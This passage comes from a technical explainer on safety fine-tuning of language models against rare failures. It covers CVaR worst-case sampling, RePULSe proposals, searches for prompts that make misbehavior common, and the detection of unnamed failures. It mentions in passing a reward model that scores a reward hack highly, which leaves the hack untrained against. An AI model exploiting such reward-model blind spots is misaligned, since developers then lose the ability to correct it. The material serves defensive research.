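Chaudhary and colleagues stress that each batch must contain enough bad cases. This was easy for them because many of their prompts were already toxic. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a batch of 500 has only a 5% chance of containing it. In batches without the failure, the "worst 1%" is the five harmless answers with the lowest rewards. If all the harmless answers have the same reward, none falls below the cutoff and the update is zero, as in an unmixed group.

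Even with perfect sampling, CVaR only multiplies the penalty by a constant. In the example used for RePULSe, training on the worst 1% would make the push 100 times as large as in ordinary RL. That would be 0.1 for a failure rate of one in 1,000, but 0.0001 for one in a million, less than a twentieth of RePULSe's push.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that lets users choose α after training, but it still samples from the model itself. For agents, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that complete rollouts rarely reach the steps where the worst outcomes begin, such as a tool returning a wrong value. Its method estimates CVaR by choosing which steps to sample, much as MiRL chooses where to start.

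### Searching for prompts

A developer can also search for prompts that make the misbehavior common, since rewording a prompt can by itself raise the probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues suggest guiding such searches with their probability estimates, because these can show progress long before any harmful answer appears.

Prompt search fits easily into ordinary RL because the answers still come from the model and need no importance weights. But the penalty applies to the prompts the search found, and it may not carry over to the original wording, especially if the search produced strings no user would type. Zhao and colleagues see prompt search and sampling from a proposal as complementary, because a proposal can supply more bad answers to the prompts a search has found.

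### Behaviors that nobody has named

To use any of these methods, you need to know something about the misbehavior in advance. MiRL needs a name and a definition for its judge. RePULSe and CVaR work without a name, but only if the reward model gives the behavior a low score. If it gives a hack a high score instead, RePULSe's target steers the proposal away from the hack, so the proposal will produce it even less often than the model being trained does. Logit path extrapolation and the method of Angell and colleagues need a less safe model that fails in the same way as the original.

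Ordinary rollouts can contain misbehavior that nobody thought to define, but someone has to notice it. If a new kind of misbehavior occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, a reviewer who reads a random 1% of a run with 16,000 rollouts has only a 15% chance of seeing it.

MiRL's catalogue is a partial answer, since it came from ordinary attempts and a general instruction to flag bad steps. But MiRL targeted only the kinds of mistake that made up at least 1% of the 12,746 flagged steps, or about 128 instances. A misbehavior that occurred once in 1,000 attempts would have appeared about four times in the roughly 4,000 attempts and gone untargeted, like nearly half of all the mistakes. That cutoff makes sense for improving test scores. For safety, a developer could have a person read the untargeted mistakes and build prefixes from a single serious case, since one recorded instance is enough to restart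 the model just before the mistake.
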